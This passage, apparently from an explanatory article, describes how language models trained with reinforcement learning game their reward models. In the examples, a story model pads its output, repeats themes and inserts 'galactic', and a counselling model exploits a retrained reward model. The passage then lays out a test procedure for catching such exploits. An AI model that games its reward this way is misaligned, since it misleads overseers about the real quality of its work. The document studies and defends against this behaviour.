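5. The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

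The reward for output $y$ to request $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the output has flaw $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A story that scores 12 but has three of the flaws ends up with 10.5, behind a story that scores 11 and has none.

The researchers trained a Qwen model to write short stories and found 15 flaws in them. At step 10, GLM 5.2 identified pseudo-profound dialogue, in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or go in circles. By step 25, the stories were padded with extra scenes and epilogues that repeated the theme. Later flaws included refrains that repeated a line of the prompt, and villains who changed sides after one short speech.

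The table shows scores on EQ-Bench, a separate creative writing benchmark, next to the reward model's own scores:

| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score fell. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties mostly prevented this decline, and the model trained with them wrote stories that scored higher on the benchmark despite earning a lower reward.

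We don't know whether people would prefer those stories, because Baldo and colleagues report no comparison by human readers. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the benchmark, so the test was not fully independent. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, two other judge models confirmed the improvement, but the researchers report no such check for stories.

The counselling experiment also tested a more obvious remedy, teaching the reward model about the flaws. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with flawed ones, and trained a new reward model. The trained counsellor exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different flaws. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out human preferences (78.5% and 78.6%). Accuracy on ordinary pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model resists exploitation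 under optimisation.

### A practical test procedure

The procedure below combines five tests. Researchers have used each one in some form, but none of the studies proposes the whole procedure.

**Score deliberately bad outputs.** This can be done before any training. For the limerick about a cat that hates rain, an evaluator could try these:

| Bad output | What it may score well on | What should catch it |
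|---|---|---|
| The request, repeated | Value, if this means how easily a model can guess the request | A check of lines and rhymes |
| Random words | Surprisal or distance in meaning | Any sound measure of value |
| An existing limerick about a wet cat, copied | Value | Overlap with existing works |
| A good limerick followed by unrelated text | Originality or diversity | A judge that reads the whole response |

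Each should get a lower total score than an ordinary, competent limerick. If one doesn't, a generator can probably exploit the score in the same way. CDAT's comparison with random nouns is a test of the second kind, and DQO's model learned the fourth exploit during training.

An evaluator can also damage outputs one feature at a time. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, did this to literary passages and had a model judge score them. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average, while damaging the structure lowered it by 2.8 and damaging the voice by 2.3. An evaluator could remove a limerick's rhymes and compare the loss in value with the gain in originality. If the gain is larger, training is likely to remove the rhymes too.

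Bad examples reveal only the flaws that somebody thought to test, and few people would have thought of "galactic". They can also become less useful once published, so new examples are safer. After Heilig published an earlier version of his experiment, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment" and suspected that OpenAI had adapted the model to recognise them.

Separate figures for originality, adherence, quality and length, before and after training, show when a gain on one measure came with a loss on another. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) does much of this for uses of everyday objects, rating originality, surprise and utility separately and applying a pass/fail check for validity.

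An evaluator who scores only story quality can miss a failure to meet the requested length. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write long stories. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, it scored 44.1 for story quality, slightly below the 47.1 of Google's larger Gemma 4 31B. But Gemma wrote only 36% of the requested length on average, compared with 72% for the trained model. The judge scored the stories without the requested length, so it couldn't take these shortfalls into account.

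An evaluator should report the share of outputs that are both original and adherent alongside the average scores for originality and adherence, since a generator can raise both averages by making some outputs more original and others more adherent. Even this share won't reveal whether one of the scores measures the wrong thing. AddCarbon, for example, did well on all five of GuacaMol's scores.

**An evaluator can check adherence with a test that wasn't used in training.** This detects a generator that has learned the quirks of its training judge. *RLMR*, for example, used separate instruction-following benchmarks. A program can count lines and syllables, and people or a different judge model can assess tone.

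Using a different judge for evaluation than for training won't reveal a weakness that both judges share. Rajendhran and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in training and GPT-5.4 for most of the quality scores. They noticed that the model they were training wrote purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. In the final human evaluation, readers still found some of its writing too heavy and full of jargon. They preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so the gain was real despite this fault.

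Reading the highest-scoring outputs is a better way to find ones that exploit the score than reading a random sample. Suppose 10 outputs in 1,000 exploit the score and therefore rank at the top. A random sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including any of them, while the top 20 includes all ten. The outputs should come from many different prompts, because a story about a galactic empire looks harmless until the same theme appears in dozens of others.

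This is the best way to find an exploit that nobody predicted, but it shows little about typical outputs. To judge those, readers need to compare random samples from before and after training without knowing which is which. Small improvements take many comparisons to confirm. If readers prefer the new outputs 55% of the time, it takes roughly 400 independent comparisons to rule out an even split with the usual 95% confidence.

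An evaluator can repeat the tests under stronger optimisation, either by comparing best-of-10 with best-of-1,000 or by testing the model at several points in training. If the training score keeps rising while independent scores level off or fall, as in the story experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the gain may not be real. Their unpenalised model's benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and later fell to 54.8, a drop that a single test at the peak would have missed.

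This test detects flaws that appear only when the generator searches hard enough to find them. It works only if the independent score is sound, and it can't rule out exploits that only a stronger search would find. A generator that passes with best-of-1,000 needs testing again before anyone uses the same score to train it.
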